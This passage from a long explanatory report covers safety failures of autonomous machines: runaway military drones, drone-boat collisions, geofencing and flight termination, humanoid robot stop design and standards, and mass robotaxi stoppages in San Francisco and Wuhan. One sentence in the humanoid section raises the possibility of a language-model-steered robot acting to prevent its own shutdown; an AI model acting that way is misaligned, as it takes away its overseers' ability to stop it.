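The Army also failed to find the drone. It searched near the launch site and concluded that the Shadow had probably broken up nearby. The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* gives the launch time as 17:16, so most of the flight took place after dark, which may be why nobody reported seeing it. Soldiers from Fort Carson recovered the wreck after the hiker found it. The drone was harmless by then only because it had already crashed without hitting anyone.

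### Drone boats and more recent accidents

A boat can stop more safely than an aircraft, since it floats when its engine is off. But other vessels may still hit it, just as cars may hit a driverless taxi stopped in a traffic lane.

David Jeans of Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents in US Navy tests. In a test off California that July, an autonomous boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat rammed it and vaulted over its deck. One boat was built by Saronic and the other by BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage in which the moving boat appears to continue on its course after the impact. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea vessel under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers pulled the support boat's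 captain from the water.

According to Jeans, an anonymous source with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and both makers declined to comment, so this explanation depends on that source alone. The Pentagon unit that had acquired technology for the tests has since paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. Jeans does not report any failed attempt to stop either moving boat, so both accidents look like malfunctions rather than runaways, although even a malfunction lasting seconds can throw someone into the sea.

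Reuters reported in *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a Silicon Valley startup* (2026) that the V-BAT, a military drone made by Shield AI, had crashed more than 50 times in 18 months. A Cessna carrying a company employee and his child had to swerve to avoid a V-BAT. Shield AI defended its safety record and said operational mishaps were common for this kind of drone. A crash endangers people nearby but, unlike a runaway, doesn't require anyone to chase the drone across a state or decide whether to shoot it down.

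### Geofences and flight termination

When the lost-link procedure fails, two other safeguards can contain a drone. A geofence is a boundary stored in the drone's computer as a set of coordinates. The computer compares the drone's position with the boundary and makes the drone turn back, hold or land if it gets too close. A flight termination system ends the flight, for example by cutting the engine, forcing the drone into a dive, releasing a parachute or setting off an explosive charge.

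A geofence needs no radio contact with the operator, so it can work after the link is lost. It does need a correct position and working software. If the position is wrong, the drone may fly straight through the fence or turn back for no reason. A geofence around the Patuxent River test area might have turned the Fire Scout back, but it might not have worked if it ran in the same program that had just failed to follow the lost-link procedure. Running the geofence on a separate computer with its own satellite receiver is safer, but adds weight and another part that can break.

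The fence also has to be inside the real boundary, because the drone travels a distance *vt* before it reacts, where *v* is its speed and *t* the delay, and then needs room to turn. The radius of a level turn is *v*² / (*g* tan *φ*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* the angle of bank. At the Shadow's average speed of about 34 metres per second, with a three-second delay and a 30-degree bank, the delay distance and turn radius add up to about 300 metres.

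A fence that cuts the engine needs much more room, because the drone can keep gliding. A drone that glides ten metres forward for every metre it drops could travel another 30 kilometres from 3,000 metres up. Cutting the engine alone would therefore be a poor way to protect a nearby town. Forcing the aircraft into a dive or a tight spiral would bring it down much closer to where the system was triggered.

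Any termination system can destroy a working aircraft if it is triggered by mistake. The blog Christian Fighter Pilot cites a Pentagon test report in which a wire from an operator's headset pressed the space bar and started a Fire Scout's self-destruct mechanism. The blog considers the news coverage of this sensationalist. Still, a serious command should not depend on a key that a loose wire can press. Requiring two separate actions would prevent most such accidents, but it would also slow down an operator who needed to end a flight.

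Suppose a fleet of drones worth $1.5 million each, roughly the price of a Shadow, flies 100,000 hours, with a false trigger every 20,000 hours and a runaway every 50,000. The system then destroys five good drones, worth $7.5 million, to stop two runaways. If the runaway drones would have been lost anyway, the system pays for itself only when the average runaway would have done more than $3.75 million of harm to other people and their property. These rates are invented, but the example shows why the system's value depends on where the drones fly. A single crash in a city could easily do that much harm, while most runaways over a desert range would hit nothing.

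To send a termination command, an operator also needs a link separate from the one that failed, with its own transmitter, receiver and power supply, and preferably its own antenna. Such a link could have helped in 1956 whether the fault was in the transmitter or the receiver. In 2017, a second radio with the same 77-mile range would have given the Army about an hour to bring the Shadow down, but only if the Army had known that the drone was still flying. The radio would not have helped once the drone was over Colorado.

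Designers can avoid needing a second link by making the drone end its own flight after a set time without a signal, much like the European stop rule for ground machinery. A short timer would destroy aircraft during ordinary lost links, while a long one would let a runaway get further. For the Fire Scout, a timer set between about 30 and 55 minutes would have left operators time to recover the helicopter undamaged, as they did. If they had failed, it would have ended the flight before the helicopter reached Washington, even at the higher of the two speeds. But someone would have had to set the timer before take-off, without knowing which way the helicopter would go.

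## Humanoid robots and the problem of switching them off

A robot standing on two legs falls if somebody cuts its power, as a flying drone does. Robot arms bolted to a factory floor mostly don't have this problem, so for decades engineers could treat switching a robot off as safe, and the hard part was doing it in time.

### Kenji Urada and the barrier that cut the power

Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died on 4 July 1981 at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. He had gone to check a malfunctioning robot that stood behind a safety barrier. Opening the barrier would have shut off the robot's power, but Urada jumped over the barrier and then apparently started the robot by accident. It pinned him against a neighbouring machine, and his co-workers could not stop it because they didn't know how it worked.

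A robot killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, more than two years before Urada's death. Newspapers have nonetheless often called Urada the first person killed by a robot.

The switch at Akashi detected only whether the barrier was open, so the safety system's process model treated a closed barrier as an empty cell. The regional labour standards bureau investigated and concluded that the workers were not familiar enough with the machines and that the machines were not sufficiently regulated. The plant removed the robot and put man-high fences around the other two. Higher fences make it more likely that a cell is empty when its barrier is closed, but they would not have helped the co-workers, who needed a stop control they could reach and recognise.

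Makers of humanoids want to sell them for work among people, where there is no fence at all.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once. The machine then coasts to a halt, or brakes stop it.
- Category 1 uses the motors to bring the machine to rest and then cuts their power.
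- Category 2 also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on, so the motors can hold it in position.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power can start moving again.

Cutting the power immediately works well for a factory arm. Its joints typically have spring-loaded brakes that clamp shut when the electricity goes off, so the arm stops and stays in place. A humanoid, however, needs power to stay upright. Its computer reads the tilt of the body and adjusts the ankles, knees and hips many times a second, and without those corrections the robot falls. Brakes would keep it from folding at the knees and hips, but it would still topple over with its joints locked.

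The energy of the fall is the robot's mass times the acceleration due to gravity times the drop in its centre of mass. For a 70 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.6 metres, this is 70 × 9.81 × 0.6, or about 410 joules, the same as a 10 kg weight dropped from just over four metres. An unimpeded fall would take 0.35 seconds, so a bystander would barely have time to react. Friction in the joints makes a real collapse somewhat slower.

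The statue-like fall is worse for anyone standing in front. If the robot resembles a uniform rod 1.8 metres tall, its head reaches the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.8), or about 7.3 metres per second (26 kilometres per hour). The floor and the robot would absorb much of the energy, but a child in the way could still be seriously injured.

Keeping the power on prevents the robot from falling but leaves a possibly faulty machine able to move. A controlled stop followed by a power cut is a possible compromise, but a humanoid needs working sensors and software to sit, kneel or lie down before the power goes off. The fault that made somebody press the stop button may be in those sensors or that software.

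The dilemma mostly disappears when the robot isn't holding itself up. A robot lying on the floor can't fall, and one hanging from a secure crane will only go limp. This matters when judging the videos of humanoids that have alarmed people since 2025, because several of those robots were on the floor or on a crane.

### The robots that flailed on a crane

A video that spread on X in early May 2025 shows a humanoid robot hanging from a crane with two men beside it. The robot suddenly flails its arms and legs, knocks over equipment and forces the men back. Ngo (2025), in *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*, identifies it as an H1, a full-size model made by Unitree.

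Accounts of how the episode ended differ. Ngo reports that one of the men regained control by adjusting the support structure. According to Boing Boing (2025), he pulled the crane back and the robot stopped moving once it hung in the air. Heise online's *Malfunction* reports that the test engineers switched the robot off before it could injure anyone. All three accounts could be true, since a viewer might not notice someone pressing a button on a remote control.

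Nobody has established why the robot flailed. TechSpot describes the video as undated and the cause as unclear, and Unitree did not comment at the time. New Atlas offers two guesses. The robot's head was tied to the stand, which may have upset its sense of balance and made it correct violently for a fall that wasn't happening, or the workers may have run a program that did not execute as expected.

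In a similar accident that July, another H1, belonging to the robot-combat company REK, flailed on a crane until the whole apparatus crashed down, narrowly missing technicians. Dynamic Business quotes an explanation from REK's Cix Liv: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground." A policy here is a trained program that turns sensor readings into commands for the joints. If it has learned to balance on a floor, it relies on the body moving when a leg pushes. In the air the push has no such effect, so the program may respond with larger and larger movements.

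Nobody had independently verified the clip, according to *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025). Liv's explanation is still fairly credible because it blames his own team, although a company that stages robot fights may not mind a frightening video.

The same explanation probably does not apply to the May video if, as Boing Boing describes, that robot stopped moving when it was lifted clear. Liv's robot flailed because its feet were off the ground. New Atlas's guess about the tether fits the May footage better.

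### The robot on the floor in Beijing

Footage from the World Robot Conference, held in Beijing from 19 to 23 August 2026, shows a humanoid on its back, thrashing its arms and legs while several people try to hold it down. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) traces the footage to a video report by the Chinese news portal Cnwest, which makes it less likely to be fake.

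NDTV reports that the robot fell after its remote-control connection "reportedly failed" and that its operators appeared to struggle to power it down. The article embeds a post on X that makes both claims and may be their source. NDTV doesn't name the maker or quote anyone who examined the robot.

A viewer can't see a radio link fail or tell why the people on the floor were using their hands. The robot may have had no stop button, or may have been lying on it. The helpers, like Urada's co-workers, may not have known where the button was, or they may have pressed it without effect. These possibilities call for different remedies, and only the maker or an investigator could tell which is right.

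The robot had already fallen over, so it did not need power to keep its balance. If its link did fail and nobody could stop it, this was a brief runaway. In that case, the safe response to a lost signal that its program should have included was either missing or did not work.

### The kick in Shaoxing

On 7 September 2026, in the eastern Chinese city of Shaoxing, a humanoid robot kicked the controller out of its operator's hand. According to La Voce di Venezia's *A Shaoxing un robot radiocomandato sfiora un ingegnere*, the video shows the robot making a movement like an attack after the program starts, then turning and kicking towards the engineer. The controller flies away, and the robot bows. The engineer was unhurt.

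Reports disagree about many of the other details. Khaama Press describes a public demonstration in which the man dodged one kick before another hit the controller. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) reverses that order. HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα* says a Unitree robot kicked away a mobile phone in a workshop. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes the robot to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

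The incident more likely happened in the workshop than at the public show, because the clip came from security cameras and, according to Libero 24x7's *Cina, robot fuori controllo*, the engineer posted it himself.

RT en Español reports that the developers blamed either faulty feedback in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor, but Khaama Press reports that they had not announced any cause. Even if RT en Español is right, the developers suspected two possible faults and had not established the cause. The bow suggests a simpler explanation, that the robot performed a stored martial-arts routine from beginning to end and the engineer was standing where the kick was due to land. However, a robot with a bad sensor might also finish its routine, so the bow doesn't rule out a fault.

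Other kicks seem to have come from robots more or less following their programs. In December 2025 a Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid, kicked an engineer during a "combat" routine that was meant to be synchronised with him. Global Times' *Unitree responds to Musk-commented G1 robot ‘vicious kick’ video* reports Unitree's statement that the buyer had developed the routine and that Unitree had supplied only the hardware. The blogger who posted the clip blamed a technical delay, which would make this a timing hazard. The two accounts are compatible, but Unitree's is mainly about who was responsible.

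In June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a small child in the stomach at a public demonstration. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". If so, no fault-detection system would have stopped the kick. An emergency stop would not have helped much either, because a kick is over before most people can press the button, but keeping the audience further away would have kept the child out of reach.

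Distance also matters when a robot takes hold of someone. *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (Ticong, 2026) describes a humanoid that pulled a student into a hug during a performance at a university in Xi'an in April 2026. Staff had to drag the robot off.

These clips don't show how often humanoids go wrong. China alone shipped more than 40,000 of them in the first half of 2026, according to an industry report cited in China.org.cn's *China's humanoid robots move from exhibition floors to real-world applications* (2026). A handful of viral videos is tiny by comparison, but many accidents presumably happen off camera or in companies that don't release the footage. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, argues that the main danger is governments falling behind the spread of embodied AI, and finds that no widely adopted public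 framework tracks its deployment quickly and precisely enough. Without a register of humanoids and a duty to report accidents, nobody can calculate an accident rate. The clips also give no evidence of a robot acting to prevent its own shutdown, which is a possibility with robots steered by language models.

### What the rules require

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, has two parts, one for the robot and one for its installation in a workplace. Both came out in new editions in 2025. The standard requires an emergency stop that cuts power at once or after a controlled halt. It also requires a separate protective stop, which devices such as gate switches and light curtains trigger automatically. The protective stop may leave the power on if a safety system checks that the robot stays still.

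Anyone who programs a robot arm from inside the fence also has to hold an enabling switch, and the arm can move only while the switch is half pressed. Such a switch, which stops the robot if the person lets go or clenches their hand in fright, would have been useful in Shaoxing.

These rules suit an arm that stays in one place. In its case for a new standard, BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility. The standard for driverless industrial trucks covers mobile machines but excludes robots that have to balance.

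The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more general. It requires an emergency stop to halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and to trigger protective movements where necessary. Cutting power is the quickest way to stop a standing humanoid, but it makes the robot fall, which is an additional risk. The wording therefore seems to allow a robot to lower itself to the floor before power is cut, though it doesn't specify how many seconds that may take.

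The Regulation requires a machine to cut the power to its motors after a normal stop. A machine that needs power while stopped, as a standing humanoid does, must instead monitor and maintain the stopped condition. A power failure must not create a dangerous situation. A humanoid should therefore sit down before its battery runs out, though this won't help if a broken cable cuts the power.

Makers usually show that they comply with such general rules by following a detailed standard, but balancing robots do not yet have one. ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill the gap. It covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, an early stage at which national standards bodies comment on the text. ISO's public abstract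 gives the scope but no stopping rules, and any rules in the draft could still change.

Novanta, a component supplier that is helping to draft the standard, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work on the standard began in July 2025 and has a three-year timeline. It says the drafters want to define safety outcomes and let makers decide how to achieve them. Such a rule might require a robot to reach a stable position after a stop without specifying how. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists a European version as a project that began in March 2026.

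If the drafters keep to their timeline, the standard will appear around July 2028, about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation takes effect. Until then, makers can sell humanoids in the EU but will have to make their own case that the stopping functions are safe. A careful maker could do this well, but without the standard, careless makers and the authorities that check their work will have less to judge that case against.

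The new standard will also leave out many of the robots in the videos. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover an exhibition hall like the one in Beijing. It also excludes robots that an operator steers entirely by remote control. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers service robots outside industry, but its revised version, *Safety requirements for service robots* (ISO, 2024), was still unpublished in spring 2026. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key standards lag behind the technology and that researchers write about standards less often than about physical safety.

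### Choosing a way to stop

A stop button on the robot's body is the simplest design. If the button physically breaks the circuit between the battery and the motors, it works even when the radio has failed and the computer has crashed. But somebody has to come within range of the arms and legs to press it, and a standing robot may fall on that person when it loses power. A button on the back can't be reached when the robot is lying on it, so the robot needs at least one more on the front.

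A wireless stop lets people halt the robot from a distance. It should have its own radio channel, or the fault that blocks the operator's commands may also block the stop. Someone also has to be holding it. In Shaoxing, a colleague holding a second transmitter a few metres away could have stopped the robot after the first transmitter was flung away.

The Machinery Regulation requires remote-controlled machines to stop automatically when they lose the control signal. This protects against a dead radio or a flat transmitter battery. It would not have helped in Shaoxing, because a controller that has been kicked across a room may keep transmitting unless it has an enabling switch that opens when the operator lets go.

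It is hard to choose how long the robot should wait after losing its signal before it responds. Suppose the signal in a crowded exhibition hall drops out for more than half a second once an hour. If every such dropout cut the power, a robot on show eight hours a day would fall 40 times in a five-day conference. Its staff would soon lengthen the delay or disable the function. But with a delay of five seconds, an H1 running at 3.3 metres per second, the top speed Dynamic Business gives, could travel 16.5 metres before it began to stop. A short delay is practical only if the response is gentle, such as standing still after half a second and sitting down after two.

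That makes a controlled descent the best response to most lost signals. The motors act as brakes while the robot lowers itself, and then the power goes off. Absorbing 410 joules over 1.5 seconds means an average of about 270 watts, which should be manageable for motors that can lift the robot out of a crouch. But a robot that has misjudged which way is up, as New Atlas suggests the H1 did, can't sit down safely.

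A maker can limit that risk with a timer that is independent of the main computer and cuts the power after, say, two seconds, whatever the robot is doing. By then the robot is on the floor, unless the descent has failed, in which case it falls or goes limp two seconds later than it would have with an immediate cut. That delay is a good reason to keep a button on the body that cuts the power at once, in case the robot is crushing somebody's hand.

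Designers can also soften the fall. The kind of electric motor common in robot joints resists turning when its windings are connected to each other, even with no battery. A relay that connects the windings whenever the power goes off would make the knees fold more slowly, though it would not keep the robot from tipping over.

The Beijing robot did not need a gentle descent, because it was already on its back. A tilt sensor with its own simple circuit could detect that position and cut the power immediately. A robot also tilts when it bends down to lift a box, so the sensor should cut the power only after somebody has pressed stop or the signal has been lost.

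## Robotaxi fleets that stopped all at once

A driverless taxi stays upright when it stops, so its maker can have it stop for almost any fault. Choosing where to stop is harder, because a robotaxi that halts in a traffic lane blocks everyone behind it. Large numbers of robotaxis blocked traffic this way in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026, on a single evening in each city.

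### When a driverless car cannot continue

The computer in a driverless car uses sensors to detect what is around it, predicts how other road users will move, and picks a path. Sometimes it finds no path that is safe enough. This can happen when a sensor fails, when the weather is worse than the maker planned for, or when the scene is ambiguous, such as a junction where the traffic light is out and the drivers are all hesitating.

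If the car is working properly and only the scene is unclear, it can request remote assistance, in which people elsewhere advise it without steering it continuously. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes how this works at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The car sends a request, an operator advises it on the safest action, and the car then typically drives on by itself.

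If the car can't go on even with help, it should stop safely. SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, calls the result a minimal risk condition and describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car parked in a lay-by meets this description, but it is less clear whether a car stopped in a traffic lane does. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum for how safe the stop must be. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he adds that the answer may affect how a car is classified. A "level 4" car is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. If it pauses in a live lane to wait for remote assistance, in a way a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs in level 3, where a person must be ready to take over.

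On an ordinary day the pause lasts so short a time that the classification hardly matters to other drivers.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, where Waymo was running about 1,000 cars.

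Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could go. This precaution dated from the company's early deployments and had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal, answers slowed down, and some cars stood waiting at junctions where the signals were dark. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended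 the service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops, about two per car, that lasted two minutes or more and in which they could not proceed without outside help. Over 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. It also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to count stops as cars.

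Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all the stops had happened at dark signals, the cars would have made more than three-quarters of their 7,000 crossings without a long wait. The cars could mostly handle the driving, but a minority of long stops was enough to cause serious trouble.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transit agency filed for itself and the police, fire and emergency departments, describes some of that trouble. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another fully blocked a street that a fire crew needed, and a dispatcher who phoned Waymo about it was still on hold ten minutes later. Stalled Waymos blocked city transit vehicles seven times, once for 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher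 spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city found 42 reports of incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes many others went unreported because its staff had more urgent work.

One of these incidents doesn't fit Waymo's timeline. Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic. This was more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, so that car must have stopped for some other reason.

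### What caused the delay

The official explanation, from Waymo itself, is that too many requests arrived at once. Before the company gave this explanation, experts who spoke to the press suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections. Smith suggested the same cause, but also said that the cars might have rejected operators' advice or that Waymo might have been managing its queue of requests badly.

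The figures count against a general loss of connection, because a car waiting for an answer could hardly have driven on if none could reach it. They don't rule out dead spots or bad queue management, and Waymo has since told the city that it has created a system for deciding which problems to handle first. At a hearing in March 2026, the company said it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If all 70 had been on duty, each would have served about 36 of the 2,500 cars in Waymo's national fleet. But SFCTA notes that Waymo declined to give the ratio of operators to cars or to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from a shortage of staff.

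An example with invented figures shows how quickly such a shortage can grow. Suppose remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour and the fleet normally sends 400. Most cars get an answer almost at once. Then a blackout raises demand to 2,400 requests an hour, and the backlog grows by 1,800 an hour. After ten minutes 300 requests are waiting, so the next car to ask for help waits half an hour. After an hour the wait is three hours. If power then returned and demand fell back to 400, the staff would shrink the backlog by only 200 requests an hour and would need nine hours to clear it.

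This overstates how large the backlog can get. A car waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests, so the backlog can't exceed the number of cars. Suppose there are 800 cars and each sends three requests per hour of driving, which gives the same 2,400 requests an hour at the start. As cars stop, demand falls until it matches the 600 answers an hour, with 200 cars moving and 600 stopped, each waiting an hour for its answer. San Francisco's evening was much milder, but the example shows how three-quarters of a fleet can be stationary while every car and operator is working properly.

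It also suggests why suspending the service didn't clear the streets. An empty car returning to the depot still reaches dark junctions and sends queries about them. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on main roads and elevated highways in Wuhan. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) reports that calls to the traffic police began at about 8:57 p.m. The police later said that all passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt, although some online videos showed other vehicles running into the stopped cars.

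A traffic officer said the stoppage affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Estimates of Apollo Go's fleet in the city range from more than 500 cars to more than 1,000, the figure in The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). So between a tenth and a fifth of the fleet stopped, unless the officer's count was too low. A complete explanation would have to include why the other cars did not stop.

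One passenger, a man surnamed Lu, spent nearly two hours in a car that had halted on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because lorries were passing on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a video in which his calls to the car's help line are repeatedly cut off. When he reached customer service on another number, they promised to send a specialist, who had not arrived nearly an hour later. He called the police, who arrived at around 11 p.m. with an Apollo Go driver. Another passenger told a Chinese newspaper that somebody answered his car's SOS button within seconds, and he got out. Lu may have called when the help line was busier.

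### Official findings and conjecture about Wuhan

The only official finding is the police's preliminary one of a system failure, which rules out very few causes. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that an automated message in Lu's car gave the cause as a "network issue", and customer service gave much the same explanation to the passenger who got out. But this may be a stock phrase, and Baidu did not publicly explain the cause.

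Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central computers than suffered a fault in their driving software. By July, *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal ifeng, stated as fact that the cars had lost their connection to the cloud and that this had triggered a minimal-risk stop on the spot, but it named no source. This explanation is still conjecture, but it is the most plausible one offered, because it accounts for many cars stopping together and agrees with what the passengers heard.

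Carscoops reports a different account from an unnamed source, that Baidu's engineers sent a command for the cars to stop and collect data. It puts the number of cars at around 200. Kiến Thức's *200 robotaxi tê liệt giữa đường*, in Vietnamese, makes the same claim but adds no evidence. If the account is true, the connection to the cars was working and they carried out the command. In STPA terms, the engineers' command would have been harmful in its context, since stopping to collect data may be fine in a car park but not on a ring road.

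Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it would publish the results of its investigation. Regulators meanwhile suspended new robotaxi permits nationwide. In early August, ifeng reported that passengers could again call Apollo Go cars in three Wuhan districts. But *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), a 5 September article on the Chinese trade site FintecDaily, says Baidu had still not disclosed what caused the stoppage or what it had fixed.

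### Why a hundred stops are worse than one

When one robotaxi stops in a lane, other drivers go round it and a recovery crew soon arrives. The maker can reasonably decide that stopping is safer than driving on when the software can't work out what to do. But if a hundred cars stop, they can block the roads that the crews need, and Smith noticed in the San Francisco footage that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering the cars' requests for help in the order they arrive then wastes effort, because the second car in a line can't act on its answer until the first has moved.

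Suppose a city has ten recovery crews and each needs half an hour per car. If one car stops every two hours, each passenger waits about half an hour. If a hundred cars stop together, the last passenger waits five hours, or longer if the resulting traffic jam delays the crews.

Many robotaxis can stop at the same moment for the same reason because they share software, servers and staff. This almost never happens with a hundred human drivers. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one fault in something shared affects many machines at once. In Wuhan the shared part may have been a server or a network. In San Francisco it was the remote staff, together with the rule that made all the cars contact them. The blackout there began outside the fleet but affected every car in the area in the same way.

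Average safety figures can hide this kind of failure. If each car in a fleet of 500 stops through some fault of its own once in 1,000 hours, the fleet has 5,000 separate stops over 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. The chance that a hundred of them fall in the same hour is practically zero. If a server also fails once in those 14 months and stops all 500 cars, the total rises by only a tenth, to 5,500, but the extra 500 stops happen together. A fleet may therefore have fewer injuries per mile than human drivers, as Waymo says its own does, and still be able to bring a district's traffic to a halt. The Next Web quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies technology policy at University College London, as saying that driverless cars can "still go wrong in completely new ways".

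### Remedies and their costs

Makers can reduce their cars' dependence on shared services by having each car handle more situations without outside help. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there can attribute dark signals to the outage and send fewer requests to staff. In the hypothetical queue above, staff could keep up if the cars sent a quarter as many requests. But cars will then cross some junctions where an operator would have told them to wait. How often this happens depends on how often operators refuse requests. If they approve nearly every one, the check prevents few accidents and Waymo loses little by dropping most of it.

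According to ifeng, a draft Chinese national standard completed in June 2026 would require the car's own system to carry out a reasonable control strategy when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. Kikar HaShabbat, an Israeli news site, reports that the requirement should become binding in July 2027.

Zhu suggests that a car which loses its link should pull over to the roadside instead of stopping in its lane. This would have spared Lu most of his two hours among the lorries. A car that has lost only its link can do this if there is somewhere to pull over, which an elevated road may not offer. Pulling over is riskier when the car's sensors are at fault or its software has misinterpreted its surroundings. In 2023 a robotaxi from General Motors' company Cruise dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over after a collision. A car therefore needs to distinguish a lost link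 from a fault of its own, and should stop where it is only for a fault. A hundred cars on the hard shoulder can still get in the way of an ambulance.

A duplicate link or server helps only if it doesn't fail along with the original. Two mobile networks may depend on the same electricity supply, and Axios reports that the San Francisco blackout knocked out mobile service as well as traffic lights. A satellite link would avoid that, but each car would need more equipment and another subscription.

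Staggered updates limit the damage from bad software. If an operator updates 25 cars a day in a fleet of 500, a fault that appears within a day stops 25 cars instead of 500. But the full update takes 20 days, which is a long time if it fixes a dangerous bug. Nobody has shown that an update caused either stoppage, and staggering updates would not have helped in a blackout. If the Carscoops story is right, a similar limit on how many cars one command can reach would have helped in Wuhan. The operator would still need a way to override the limit, perhaps with two people's approval, because it may have to stop the whole fleet quickly.

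More remote staff would help with a surge in questions, whatever its cause. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. In the invented example, meeting the full demand would take four times the staff, who would be idle five-sixths of the time on an ordinary day. Training other employees to step in would be cheaper but slower. Waymo has also set up an automatic alert for sudden rises in questions about dead signals. Such an alert costs little, and could have saved much of the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension if managers had acted on it.

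Waymo's managers told the March hearing that they hadn't cancelled trips at once because their protocol was to get riders to their destinations. That rule is sensible for a single breakdown, but in a blackout each extra trip sends another car through dark junctions.

Tests would show whether these measures work together. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, proposed that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. He and Cummings also want operators to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. San Francisco has similarly asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, tabletop exercises and, where a city requests them, exercises on the road. These requirements would take up emergency staff's time as well as Waymo's and might slow the company's expansion. To judge the plans, the city also wants data on the number,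 length and location of stops, which Waymo has treated as confidential.

Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the rule-making to address, because the company had already identified improvements. The city has the better argument, because there had been an earlier warning. SFMTA says that during an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response, and that the company dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. A drill that summer could have been as simple as calling the hotline thirty times in one evening and timing the answers.

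## Recalling and grounding autonomous machines

A drill can expose a weakness in a fleet of cars, but the maker still has to correct it. In the United States, the formal way to do this is a recall, in which the maker declares a safety defect and fixes every affected car. Officials can also ground the cars by withdrawing the company's permission to run them. Both happened to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after an accident in San Francisco in 2023.

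### Cruise, October 2023

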